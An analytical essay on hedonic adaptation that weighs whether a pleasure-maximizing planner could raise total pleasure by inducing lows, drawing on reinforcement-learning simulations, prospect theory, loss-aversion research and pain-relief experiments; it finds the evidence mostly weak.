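Adaptation probably exists because it helps animals make decisions. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) describes an explanation from economics that relies on two limits: people can feel only so good or so bad, and they can't detect very small differences in feeling. Suppose someone can distinguish only ten levels of pleasure. If those levels have to cover everything from 0 to 100, the person may not notice the difference between 52 and 58. If they cover only 50 to 60, the difference is obvious. A moving baseline keeps the sensitive part of the scale near the options a person is choosing between.

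This makes raising C on its own risky. Someone already near the most pleasure they can feel could not tell a good option from a better one. Pearce recognizes the problem, and the HedWeb talk says that intelligent behaviour depends on sensitivity to differences rather than on the absolute level of feeling. His proposal therefore needs either a wider range of pleasure or finer distinctions within it.

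Dubey and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that dissatisfaction speeds up learning. They tested it with simple learning programs whose reward at each step had three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from that action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the researchers set. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each part matters. Dubey and colleagues treat f as the agent's momentary happiness, but acknowledge that this is a great simplification.

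In the main experiments, agents searched for food in a grid of 49 squares with some walls. The square with food was worth 1, poison was worth −1, and empty squares were worth 0. The researchers tried many settings and compared the best agents of each type by the total task reward they collected.

| Environment | Task reward only | Expectations only | Comparison only | Expectations and comparison |
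|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, 2,500 steps | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Food sends the agent to a random square, 12,500 steps | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps, 5,000 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helps because it makes agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square counts as −0.95, so the agent soon rates the squares it has visited below those it hasn't and moves on. An agent that responds only to the task reward gets 0 from every empty square and wanders at random until it finds the food. Expectations help when the food moves, because an agent that has come to expect food gets a large penalty when it finds none and leaves sooner.

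The better learners are less happy. In the second environment, the comparison agent had an aspiration level of 0.05. If we ignore the weights, its happiness over 12,500 steps adds up to 772 − 625, or 147. The agent that responded only to the task reward found about half as much food, but its happiness adds up to 383.

An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would feel +0.1 on every empty square. Dubey and colleagues call such an agent deluded and think it would most likely never find the food. Yet 12,500 steps on empty squares would give it a total happiness of 1,250, more than three times that of the agent that responds only to the task reward. A maximizer that could feed the agent would therefore choose the deluded agent.

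High aspirations can also make agents less happy without increasing their reward. In another experiment, agents chose repeatedly among ten options that were almost equally good. Those with a fixed aspiration level collected an average of 4,786 units of reward and were less happy than those without one, who collected 4,792. When the options changed constantly, agents whose aspirations kept rising collected the most, but they grew steadily less satisfied. Dubey and colleagues suggest that a separate control process could keep an agent happy once it was performing well enough, though they didn't simulate this.

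### Agents that infer their own pain

In *Exploration Through Introspection*, Petrowski and Gašić (2026) added a pain signal to these agents. At each step, the agent treats negative happiness as a sign of harm and anything else as harmless. From these signs, it estimates the probability that it is in pain. It then subtracts a weighted share of that probability from its reward, and Petrowski and Gašić call the result its well-being.

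In the normal version of the signal, signs of harm are eight times as likely when the agent is in pain as when it isn't. The estimate rises to about 70 percent after one bad moment and falls below 10 percent after a good one. In the chronic version, signs of harm are equally likely whether or not the agent is in pain, and pain tends to persist.

The table shows the average task reward of the best agents when the food moved every 1,250 steps.

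| Other parts of the reward | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Task reward and expectations | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Task reward, expectations and comparison | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

In the second row, the normal agent's well-being fell below zero when the food moved but recovered before the agent found the food again, and its lifetime total was positive. The chronic agent found more food, but its total was negative. Its well-being rose to zero only while it was at the food, so eating brought only relief. When the food didn't move, the two agents did equally well.

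These results are weak evidence that agents need pain. Once an agent also compares its rewards with an aspiration level, pain improves its score by at most about 5 percent. Petrowski and Gašić searched more than 300,000 reward functions in each environment and reported the best. Among agents guided by the task reward and expectations, those with chronic pain included both the best and the worst performers.

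The chronic signal also carries almost no information. Because signs of harm are equally likely with or without pain, the agent's estimate stays at about 78 percent throughout its life. The agent just loses a fixed amount of well-being at every step.

An agent could get the same benefit by starting with high expectations. Suppose an agent responds only to the task reward and chronic pain, with both weights at 1, so that food feels like +0.22 and an empty square like −0.78. It starts by expecting 0 from every action. If the maximizer removes the pain and raises that starting expectation to 78, the agent's prediction errors are exactly the same, so it learns and behaves in the same way. The 78 comes from 0.78/(1 − 0.99), where 0.99 is the discount factor in these experiments. If the agent spends 4,000 of its 5,000 steps at the food, its well-being totals 4,000 without the pain, compared with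 100 with it.

The hopeful agent is disappointed just as often, because its prediction errors haven't changed. It is better off if pleasure is reward, but not if pleasure is doing better than expected.

### When lows stay attractive

A maximizer may be unable to change the baseline. A carer, for example, can change someone's meals but not their genes. In his interview with Joy, Pearce expects suffering to last for at least several more centuries. Without the option of raising the baseline, there are fewer alternatives to causing lows, but the lows still have to add more pleasure than they remove. A maximizer with only limited control over the baseline may also have reason to cause them. If practised relief is worth 20 units more than the pain before it, the maximizer would still cause that pain unless it could produce the 20 units directly or gain more by some other means.

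A government could also forbid the maximizer to change people's brains or genes but leave it in control of their heating and meals. This would rule out the painless way to lower people's baseline, but the maximizer could still lower it painfully, for example by leaving them in the cold for a week.

People who must keep learning are a harder case, because they need bad results to feel worse than good ones. A cook who burns a finger learns to be more careful with the pan. This is a reason to let some mistakes hurt, or at least feel less pleasant than success, but it doesn't justify lows unrelated to what the person did, such as a week without heating.

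An induced low can still be worthwhile when someone is stuck. In Daswani and Leike's example, the agent that expected moving to be slightly worse than staying would never have discovered the place that gives 2 at every step. Suppose the planner makes staying give -1 for a single step, which is enough to make the agent move. Over ten steps, the agent loses 1 from the low and 1 from the move, then gains 2 in each of the other eight steps, for a total of 14 instead of 0. If the planner could convince the agent that the other place was better, the total would be 17. The low is therefore attractive only if the planner can't persuade the agent or move it there directly.

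## How feeling responds to gains and losses

In the moving-baseline model, lows and the highs that follow them cancel out because feeling is proportional to the gap between circumstances and baseline. If a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, or if large changes have less effect per unit than small ones, someone whose circumstances fall and then recover can return to the same baseline with a total above or below zero. How feeling responds to gains and losses then matters a great deal to a maximizer that can't change the baseline directly.

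### One drop and many small improvements

The best-known candidate for that shape comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. Write z for the gap between circumstances and baseline, x − b. The theory's value function, in its usual form, is

v(z) = z^β when z is zero or more

v(z) = −λ × (−z)^β when z is below zero

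As before, λ measures loss aversion and β diminishing sensitivity. If both equal 1, lows cancel out.

To see what each feature does, suppose α is 1, so people compare today only with yesterday. The planner lowers someone's circumstances by 10 in one step, then restores them in n equal steps.

With loss aversion alone and λ at 2.25, a drop of 10 feels like −22.5. The recovery feels like +10 in total, however the planner divides it, so the person loses 12.5 overall. With diminishing sensitivity alone and β at 0.5, the same drop feels like only −3.2, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. If the recovery comes in ten steps of 1, each feels like +1, so the person gains 6.8 overall. With this curve, total pleasure is highest when the loss comes all at once and the gains are spread out.

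With both features and a drop of size D, the total for the cycle is

total = D^β × (n^(1 − β) − λ)

This is positive when n exceeds λ^(1/(1 − β)). The table shows the total for a drop of 10 when λ is 2.25.

| Steps back up | β = 1 | β = 0.88 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.5 | −9.5 | −4.0 |
| 6 | −12.5 | −7.7 | +0.6 |
| 10 | −12.5 | −7.1 | +2.9 |
| 100 | −12.5 | −3.9 | +24.5 |
| 1,000 | −12.5 | +0.3 | +92.9 |

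At a β of 0.5, six steps are enough to make up for the loss, and ten steps give about +2.9 per cycle, compared with 0 for leaving the person alone. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated β at 0.88 in 1992, and at that value the cycle needs about 860 steps, which would take more than two years at one improvement a day.

Those steps would also be very small. If the drop is ten degrees of warmth, each of the 860 steps is about a hundredth of a degree, so a real person wouldn't notice it or get any pleasure from it. The formula still counts each step as a pleasure because the curve is steepest right next to zero, which is also why the totals in the last column keep growing as the steps multiply.

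The gain at a β of 0.5 is fragile, though it doesn't depend on imperceptible steps. If α is 0.5, the person still feels below neutral for two periods after the drop, and the recovery needs twelve steps to at least break even. The example also assumes that people adapt completely. Over the ten-step cycle, the person is 10 units short in the first period, 9 in the second and so on, or 55 unit-periods in all. If each unit of warmth or comfort has a lasting value of more than about 0.05 per period, the gain of 2.9 disappears.

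Making a person's conditions worse is useful only if the person already has the best conditions the planner can provide. If conditions could still be better, the planner can improve them in small steps without taking anything away first.

Where the cycle does increase total pleasure, there is little reason to make the low severe. At a β of 0.5, the gain is proportional to the square root of the drop, so a drop of 0.1 yields a tenth of the gain from a drop of 10, which is a hundred times larger.

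### Slow deprivation and sudden restoration

EFavDB's post *Utility engines* recommends the opposite cycle, in which the planner lowers someone's consumption gradually and then restores it all at once. In its model, feeling depends on how fast consumption is changing. Write r for the rate of change, which is negative when consumption is falling, and m and q for two positive constants. Then

feeling = m × r + q × r × |r|

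Over a full cycle the first term adds up to zero. The second grows with the square of the rate, so a slow decline hardly registers but a sudden jump has a large effect. If consumption falls by D and then recovers during the last t days of a cycle of T days, the total is

total = q × D² × (1/t − 1/(T − t))

Suppose q and D are both 1 and the cycle lasts ten days. The total is about 0.9 if recovery takes one day, 99.9 if it takes a hundredth of a day (about 14 minutes), and 999.9 if it takes a thousandth of a day (about 86 seconds). The planner could apparently produce unlimited pleasure from a one-unit change by making it fast enough.

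That can't be right, and the model was not meant for such jumps. EFavDB describes it as a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by its first few terms and is reliable only for small changes. Here the approximation requires a small rate of change, but the recommended strategy makes that rate as large as possible.

If nobody can feel better than +5 at any moment, a slow decline in consumption followed by a sudden jump lowers total pleasure instead of raising it. A jump lasting a hundredth of a day adds at most 0.05, while the decline before it subtracts about 0.1. The model also leaves out any enjoyment after the jump, because it counts feeling only while consumption is changing.

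EFavDB remarks that setbacks in life tend to be sudden and progress gradual, which is the worst possible pattern in its model. That same pattern is the best under the value function with a β of 0.5. The opposite pattern does badly, with ten losses of 1 followed by a single gain of 10 totaling −19.3.

The post may still be right that people overlook slow declines. Suppose someone doesn't notice changes below a certain size but responds to larger ones with diminishing sensitivity. A planner could then turn the heating down too slowly for them to notice and turn it up again in ten noticeable steps, producing +10 with no felt loss. This is the most favourable schedule for a planner who wants to induce lows, but it works only if discomfort depends purely on comparison, and a person who hasn't noticed the room cooling may still shiver in it.

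### Whether losses feel worse than gains

Tversky and Kahneman inferred their λ, the weight of losses relative to equal gains, from people's choices. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis that puts λ between 1.8 and 2.1. A planner adding up pleasure needs to know how much losses hurt relative to how good equal gains feel. That ratio could be quite different from λ if people avoid losses that would hurt less than they fear.

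Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, compared how people expected to feel after small gains and losses with how they actually felt. They gave 51 students $5 each and told them that a coin toss would either win them another $5 or cost them $3. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. Those who lost felt better than they had predicted at both times, and those who won felt about as good as they had predicted.

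In another experiment by Kermer and colleagues, people played a card-guessing game rigged so that they finished either $4 up or $4 down. For two minutes afterwards, the winners were no happier than the losers. That counts against strong loss aversion, but it also suggests that the outcome of the game hardly affected anyone, so the experiment can't give a reliable value for λ. The losers also still had $1 of the $5 they had received at the start, whereas someone whose heating goes off has no similar gain to offset the loss.

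Larger losses show a similar gap between expectation and experience. In *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, Merkle (2019) studied private investors in Britain between 2008 and 2010, when share prices often rose and fell sharply. The investors' ratings of the returns they expected implied a λ of about 2.2, but their ratings of the returns they received implied only about 1.2. The ratings of received returns were judgments of past performance, so they may not show how the investors felt from day to day.

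*Models of Affective Decision Making* (Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed measurements. In each trial, the 56 participants chose between two shapes. One shape led to a win or a loss of between 20 pence and £12, and the other led to nothing. In some blocks of trials they rated how they felt after seeing the result, and in others they rated how they expected to feel. The researchers then fitted ten formulas to the ratings.

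The best formula used the same slope and exponent for gains and losses, which amounts to a λ of 1. The exponent, which corresponds to β, was 0.512 for expected feelings and 0.425 for experienced ones, so people overestimated the effect of large sums more than that of small ones.

The same people were still loss averse when a gamble could bring either a win or a loss, giving more weight to how the loss would feel. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) likewise conclude from earlier studies that people's loss aversion in their choices is unrelated to how happy they feel after winning or losing. A planner who took λ from people's choices would therefore probably overestimate how much a small loss hurts.

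### Whether plus three and minus three cancel

Kahneman himself helped raise an objection to this kind of evidence. In *Comparing Gains and Losses* (McGraw, Larsen and colleagues, 2010), people imagined a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing $200. They rated the loss and the gain about equally strong on a scale from bad to good, but when they compared the two directly, most thought the loss would affect them more.

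McGraw and colleagues argue that people rate losses relative to other losses and gains relative to other gains. A score of −3 may then stand for a stronger feeling than a score of +3. This matters for any planner who maximizes the net total, because adding the scores is meaningful only if −3 and +3 stand for equally strong feelings.

Charpentier and colleagues partly answered this in a follow-up study that measured feelings about gains and losses on a single scale of strength. They again found no difference, but they accept that one might appear with larger sums.

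Mukherjee, Sahay and colleagues (2017), in *Is loss-aversion magnitude-dependent?*, looked for that difference using the kinds of scale that McGraw and colleagues recommend. In one experiment, they asked 59 people in India to imagine winning or losing between 5 and 500 rupees. At 5 rupees, about 78 percent thought a gain and a loss would have the same effect. At 500 rupees, 65 percent thought the loss would have more effect and 25 percent thought the gain would. When other participants considered the same amounts as changes in a price of 5,100 rupees, the loss aversion at 500 rupees disappeared, so what counts as a large loss seems to depend on the context.

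For very small amounts, λ may be below 1. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an experiment from *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses* (Harinck, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2007) in which people rated gains of up to two euros as affecting them more than losses of the same size. At 50 euros the pattern reversed. If the ratings are taken literally, losing a euro and getting it straight back would bring a small net pleasure.

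If λ increases with the size of the loss, a mild low could increase total pleasure where a severe one would not. There is also good evidence that serious losses affect people more than equal gains in real life. *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (Boyce, Wood and colleagues, 2013) used survey data from 28,723 people in Germany and 20,570 in Britain. Falls in income affected well-being more than equal rises did, and this was not just because money matters less to richer people. Surveys of well-being don't measure feeling from moment to moment, but a planner considering a large loss should give this result more weight than one from a coin toss for $3.

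Newer studies haven't settled on one ratio. In *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022), participants rated their satisfaction with payments above and below a usual $5. Losses moved satisfaction an average of 3.48 points from neutral, and gains moved it 2.38 points, a ratio of about 1.5.

In *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?*, Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2024) asked 311 American adults about larger, imaginary sums. When the money was certain, expected feelings changed by almost the same amount for losses as for gains (0.56 and 0.55 points for the same proportional change). When it depended on a gamble, each extra $100 people could lose lowered their feelings about choosing the gamble by 0.19 points, and each extra $100 they could win raised them by 0.12. The effect of losses was about 1.6 times as large, but these were feelings about the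 decision before anyone knew the result.

### What the felt ratios would mean for a cycle

The number of steps a cycle needs to give a positive total falls quickly as λ falls. The table shows the minimum, again assuming that the baseline is the previous period's level.

| Source of the ratio | λ | Steps if β = 0.88 | Steps if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, choices | 2.25 | 861 | 6 |
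| Merkle, expected returns | 2.2 | 714 | 5 |
| *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain*, satisfaction | 1.46 | 24 | 3 |
| Merkle, experienced returns | 1.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Charpentier and colleagues, experienced feelings | 1 | 2 | 2 |

On these figures, the case for inducing lows is much stronger in studies of feeling than in studies of choice. Someone arguing that induced lows increase total pleasure could reasonably cite the studies of feeling. But the calculation also assumes that many small pleasures add up as the formula predicts, which Charpentier and colleagues did not test.

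Suppose someone loses £12 and gets it back in 60 payments of 20 pence. On Charpentier and colleagues' average figures for experienced feelings, the loss scores −2.4 and each payment about +0.4, or almost +25 for all 60. The person would get ten times as much pleasure from the repayments as displeasure from the loss. Few people would expect that, even though every sum is within the range that participants rated.

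One likely reason is that small pleasures don't last as long. The participants rated how strongly they felt at one moment, but the planner has to add up feeling over time. Losing £10 may at first feel only about two and a half times as bad as losing £1, but bother someone for much longer. If how long a feeling lasts is proportional to the amount, the total effect grows with the amount to the power 1.425. Because this exponent is above 1, one large gain would then add more pleasure than the same amount restored in small steps. Small steps help only if duration grows more slowly than the amount to the power 0.575.

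Experiments on dividing up good and bad news give the steps only mixed support. If diminishing sensitivity works as the value function assumes, two separate gains should please people more than one gain of the same total, and two separate losses should upset them more than one. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a preregistered replication, found the expected pattern for losses. People also favoured separate gains in one set of scenarios, but another set showed a small effect in the opposite direction. These judgments about short imagined scenarios suggest that taking a loss all at once hurts less, but they leave it unclear how much pleasure a planner would add by spreading out the recovery.

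### Starting from a pleasant state

People in ordinary conditions usually feel slightly better than neutral, although the value function treats the baseline as neutral. *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking* (Mellers, 2021) describes an experiment in which 151 people rated their current feelings from −5 to +5 before imagining a $200 gamble. The average was 1.34, and only 17 percent chose 0. They expected to feel 4.26 after winning and −3.54 after losing, a rise of 2.92 points and a fall of 4.88. Treating their starting point as 0 would have made the gain look stronger than the loss.

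Mellers and colleagues then varied the starting point. People expected a worsening to change their feelings more than an improvement would when the starting point was pleasant, but less when it was unpleasant. For example, people who imagined a 40-minute commute expected their feelings to rise by 3.74 points if it became 20 minutes shorter and to fall by 2.02 points if it became 20 minutes longer.

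Inducing a low would put a person in an unpleasant state from which improvements count for more, but much of the improvement would only reverse the damage. The commuting figures can be used to estimate the whole cycle of decline and recovery, although different people imagined the 20-minute and 40-minute starting points.

| Commute | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 minutes | +1.46 | +1.46 | +2.92 |
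| Rises to 40 minutes, then returns to 20 | −2.78 | +2.31 | −0.47 |

Returning to a 20-minute commute feels 0.85 points better than having had one all along. Making up for the 4.24 points lost in the first period would take about five periods at that level, but the extra enjoyment would probably fade as the person got used to the shorter commute again.

Contrast may also affect pleasant experiences less than unpleasant ones. *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* (2021) reports eight studies with 4,999 participants in which comparisons changed people's feelings about bad outcomes more than about good ones. A planner who lowers someone's standards to make dinner more enjoyable would be relying on the weaker effect.

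### Getting used to good and bad at different speeds

Even if feeling is proportional to the gap, a cycle can have a positive or negative total when people adapt to worse conditions faster or slower than to better ones. Write α₋ for the adaptation rate when circumstances are below the baseline and α₊ for the rate when they are above it. If F is the distance that the baseline falls and later regains, the total for the cycle is

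total = F × (1/α₊ − 1/α₋)

A low therefore gives a net gain if people adapt to it faster than to the recovery. The table shows a drop of 4 units that lasts one period, after which the person returns permanently to their old conditions.

| α₋ | α₊ | Displeasure | Later pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −4 | +6.4 | +2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −4 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

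In the second row, the baseline falls by 3.2 during the low and then recovers slowly. The person enjoys their old conditions in the meantime. In the last row, the baseline falls by only 2 and recovers quickly.

Loss aversion makes the condition stricter. With β still at 1, a low increases total pleasure only if α₋ is more than λ times α₊. If α₊ is 0.5 and λ is 1.2, α₋ has to exceed 0.6. If λ is 2.25, α₋ has to exceed 1.125, which requires the baseline to fall below the new level of circumstances.

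Some psychologists have argued that people recover from bad events surprisingly fast. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, find that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them, partly because they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what has happened, especially when the event is bad. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews similar evidence and concludes that people usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but are much worse at predicting how intense the feeling will be.

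None of this shows that α₋ is greater than α₊. People can recover from bad events faster than they expect but still more slowly than they get used to good ones. Lasting harm from unemployment and widowhood suggests that some bad conditions are particularly hard to adapt to. The events in these studies, such as losing a coin toss, are also often over by the time people recover. Recovery from them may not show how quickly people adapt to a condition that continues, such as being in a cold room.

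Students who lost money in a study by Kermer and colleagues recovered partly by finding a better way to look at the result. Before a coin toss, the researchers asked some of their students what they would think about if they lost $3, and later asked what they had thought about. Before the toss, 63 percent of the eventual losers' answers mentioned disappointment and 42 percent mentioned the $2 they would still have. After the loss, 29 percent mentioned disappointment and 75 percent mentioned the $2.

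That kind of recovery makes a low less painful without necessarily making the later return more pleasant. A student who is happy to have kept $2 may still have the same idea of a normal payment, and might enjoy getting the $3 back no more than any other $3. If reinterpretation cuts the displeasure of a low from 4 units to 1 but leaves the baseline unchanged, the planner still loses 1 unit and gains nothing afterwards. Fast recovery therefore gives the planner a reason to induce a low only if the baseline has also fallen.

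## What experiments show about relief, interruption and abstinence

Experimenters can test induced lows by causing mild discomfort or withholding a small pleasure, then asking people how they feel. People often enjoy what comes next, but a planner needs to know whether the whole episode, including the low, feels better than an episode without one. Few experiments were designed to measure this, though some reported enough ratings for a rough estimate.

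### Relief after a few seconds of heat

Leknes, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Relief as a Reward*, put 18 volunteers in a brain scanner with a heating device on one arm. On each of 20 trials, the volunteers saw a six-second warning. Five seconds of intense heat followed half of the warnings, and a message that no heat was coming followed the other half. After each message, the volunteers rated how pleasant their relief was, and the ratings averaged 6.6 on a scale from neutral to intensely pleasant. At the end of the session, the volunteers rated the heat at 7.5 for pain and the warnings at 6.3 for dread.

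If a point of dread, pain or relief counts equally for every second it lasts, the 20 warnings and 10 bursts of heat give a rough total of 1,131 points of dread and pain. To offset that, relief rated at 6.6 would have to last about 17 seconds after each message, or about 9 seconds if the volunteers also felt that much relief whenever the heat stopped. Leknes and colleagues didn't measure how long the relief lasted.

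Between these trials, the same volunteers spent ten seconds at a time imagining pleasant things, such as a favourite meal or the smell of a sea breeze. They rated these scenes 7.5, slightly higher than the relief. Even if the relief did make up for the dread and pain, a planner could have produced more pleasure by leaving out the heat and asking the volunteers to imagine something pleasant.

The relief also depended on a credible threat. Volunteers who dreaded the heat more, and those who were more pessimistic in general, found the relief more pleasant. The experimenters always applied heat after the first two warnings to keep the warnings convincing. A planner who wanted people to enjoy being spared pain would therefore probably have to hurt them sometimes.

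Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) reported in *The importance of context* that people can find a painful sensation pleasant. Sixteen volunteers went through two sessions of 24 trials. In one session, each trial brought either gentle warmth or moderately painful heat. In the other, it brought either the same moderate heat or intensely painful heat. After each trial, the volunteers rated the sensation from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). The table gives their average ratings and the session averages calculated from them.

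| Session | Milder outcome | Worse outcome | Session average | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth or moderate pain | +2.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | 2.7 |
| Moderate or intense pain | +1.1 | −4.0 | −1.5 | 5.7 |

The average rating of the moderate heat rose from −1.2 to +1.1 when the alternative was worse. But to produce that 2.3-point improvement, the experimenters had to replace the warmth with intense pain, which lowered ratings by 6.6 points on the other half of the trials. The session with the pleasant pain was therefore worse overall, even before subtracting the extra dread.

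A planner might keep the threat of intense pain but carry it out less often. If the moderate heat were still rated +1.1, the second session would be more pleasant overall than the first as long as intense pain came on fewer than about one trial in 13. But people would probably stop worrying about a threat that was rarely carried out, and the moderate heat would then feel worse. Gentle warmth on every trial would probably still be better, although some of its +2.6 rating may have been relief at avoiding the moderate heat.

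### Weaker than the pain, but longer

In *Pain relief as an opponent process*, Leknes, Brooks and colleagues (2008) found that stronger pain led to stronger relief, but that people rated the relief as less intense than the drop in pain that caused it. This seems to count against Solomon and Corbit's k being above 1, as it must be for relief to outweigh pain.

That doesn't show that k is below 1, because the relief may outlast the pain. In one of these experiments, three seconds of heat produced relief that peaked at about 35 percent of the scale and lasted about eight seconds (Bitar, Marchand and Potvin, 2018, *Pleasant Pain Relief and Inhibitory Conditioned Pain Modulation*). If the relief faded steadily from its peak, it would offset three seconds of pain rated at up to about 47 out of 100. Pain rated higher than that would leave a net loss.

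The 2008 experiments also suggest that a planner could add pleasure for people already in pain by ending the pain with something soothing. The experimenters made skin sore with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, and then heated it. Gently cooling the skin afterwards made the relief stronger, more pleasant and longer. Soothing treatment of this kind adds no pain, so it would make sense for a nurse treating a burn, but the result doesn't justify causing pain in order to relieve it.

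Another way to intensify relief is to make people win it. In *Doubling Your Payoff* (2015), volunteers received painful heat and played a wheel of fortune for a reduction. They rated the heat as slightly less painful (by 0.23 standard deviations) when they won the reduction than when they got the same reduction without playing. But when they played and the heat stayed the same, they rated it as much more painful (by 1.13 standard deviations) than without a chance to win.

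*Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief* (2023) reports the same imbalance on a smaller scale, with a gain of 0.16 from winning and a drop of 0.27 from losing. A planner who made relief a prize would therefore need people to win well over half the time for the gains to outweigh the losses, and it would be simpler to give everyone the relief.

### Four minutes after cold water

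The results most favourable to induced lows come from a cold-water experiment. Bitar and colleagues asked 27 healthy adults to put an arm, up to the shoulder, in 10°C water for two minutes. The volunteers rated the unpleasantness every 30 seconds during immersion and their relief every 30 seconds for four minutes afterwards. On scales of 0 to 100, unpleasantness averaged 47.9 and relief averaged 40. Relief was still at 26 when the measurements stopped.

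Henri, Marchand and colleagues (2022), in *Inter-subject variability of pleasant pain relief using a data-driven approach*, repeated the procedure with 122 people and got similar averages, of 43.6 for unpleasantness and 41.2 for relief. Multiplying each average by its duration in minutes gives 87 points for two minutes of unpleasantness and 165 for four minutes of relief. Taken at face value, the relief was worth almost twice the discomfort, and it was still continuing after those four minutes. These are the only relief experiments here in which people rated both the low and its aftermath as they happened, and they suggest a k well above 1.

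The relief scale makes that conclusion doubtful, though. A score of 0 meant "I feel relief, but no pleasure", so people had no way to report that their arm still ached or that they felt worse than before. A scale that can't go below neutral will give a positive average even if half the people feel slightly bad. The experimenters also introduced the idea of pleasant relief by asking people to imagine coming home to a warm house after 20 minutes in a snowstorm, which may have encouraged them to report pleasure.

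It is also unclear whether 40 points of relief are as good as 40 points of unpleasantness are bad. The top of the relief scale was the most intense pleasure possible, and the top of the unpleasantness scale was the most unpleasant experience imaginable. If the worst experience people can imagine is further from neutral than the best, a point of relief is worth less than a point of unpleasantness. On Henri and colleagues' averages, the relief exactly offsets the unpleasantness when a point of relief is worth about 0.53 of a point of unpleasantness.

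Averages also hide large differences between people. Henri and colleagues sorted their volunteers into four groups by how unpleasant they found the water over the two minutes. The table gives each group's total ratings, and the last column shows the balance if a point of relief offsets half a point of unpleasantness.

| Average unpleasantness | Average relief | Unpleasantness over 2 minutes | Relief over 4 minutes | Balance if relief counts half |
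|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 22.8 | 23 | 91 | +23 |
| 38.5 | 36.3 | 77 | 145 | −4 |
| 55.0 | 50.6 | 110 | 202 | −9 |
| 67.7 | 56.7 | 135 | 227 | −22 |

People who suffered more also felt more relief, but not in proportion. The ratio of relief to unpleasantness was about 4 for those who hardly minded the water and 1.7 for those who minded it most. If relief counts half as much as unpleasantness, it outweighs the unpleasantness only for those who hardly minded. A planner relying on these figures would choose discomforts that people barely mind.

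The comparison between groups also has a weakness, because everyone put their arm in the same water. Some people may give high numbers on every scale, which would make relief appear to rise with pain even if neither feeling differed much between people. To find out whether worse pain produces more relief, the experimenters would have to test the same people in water at different temperatures.

Neither study tested whether relief grows with repetition, as Solomon's theory predicts. Bitar and colleagues' volunteers put their arm in the water twice, about half an hour apart, and felt about the same relief both times. Two immersions are far too few to strengthen an opponent process, and the gap may have been long enough for it to fade. Someone who took a cold plunge every morning for a month could react differently.

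Cold water also dulls other pains for a while. In Henri and colleagues' study, people gave two minutes of painful heat on the other arm an average rating of 58.1 before the cold water and 43.7 after it. But the water was itself painful for two minutes, with a rating of 58.2. It therefore caused about four times as much pain as it prevented, and it would have prevented none for people who weren't about to be exposed to the heat.

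### Breaks in massages and television programmes

A planner can also interrupt something pleasant so that people get less used to it. *Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2013) describes a 2008 experiment by Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis in which people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would have paid more to repeat it, if it had a 20-second break in the middle. If the break replaced 20 seconds of massage, the remaining 160 seconds would have to be an eighth more enjoyable on average to give the same total pleasure.

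Breaks can make unpleasant experiences worse. In *Commercials make TV more enjoyable*, Maclean's reported that people who listened to a vacuum cleaner found the noise worse after a pause. Presumably they had begun to get used to it, and the pause undid that. A planner would therefore do better to run a vacuum cleaner without stopping, unless people enjoyed the silence enough to make up for the worse noise afterwards.

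In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) tested the effect of interruptions, which almost everybody says they dislike. In six studies, people watched a video with or without interruptions, mostly adverts, and rated how much they enjoyed it. The table gives the average ratings, where higher is better. The *Taxi* ratings compare that sitcom with another one.

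| Video and viewers | Scale | Interrupted | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode of *Taxi*, 87 students | −5 to +5 | +0.92 | −0.90 |
| Four-minute cartoon, 102 students | 1 to 7 | 5.38 | 4.47 |
| Film about ducks, 140 students | 1 to 9 | 4.13 | 3.54 |
| Two nature films, about 130 students | 1 to 9 | 5.20 | 4.62 |
| Cartoon, online viewers aged 35 or under | 1 to 9 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| Cartoon, online viewers over 35 | 1 to 9 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
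| Dance video that people tired of | 1 to 9 | 5.35 | 3.41 |
| Dance video that people did not tire of | 1 to 9 | 5.15 | 5.38 |

In most of these studies, people rated the programme but not the adverts, so a planner still has to subtract any enjoyment lost while watching the adverts. This makes little difference for the younger online viewers. They enjoyed the four-minute cartoon one point more with a 30-second advert in it, a gain of 4 points when multiplied by its length in minutes. To cancel that gain, the advert would have to rate 8 points lower than whatever they would otherwise have been doing, which is the full width of the scale. The loss could be much larger for a half-hour sitcom with several minutes of adverts.

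The study with ducks came closer to a fair comparison because everyone saw the same two adverts, either during the film or before and after it. Students who saw the film without a break enjoyed its second half less than its first, while those who saw it with breaks enjoyed both halves about equally.

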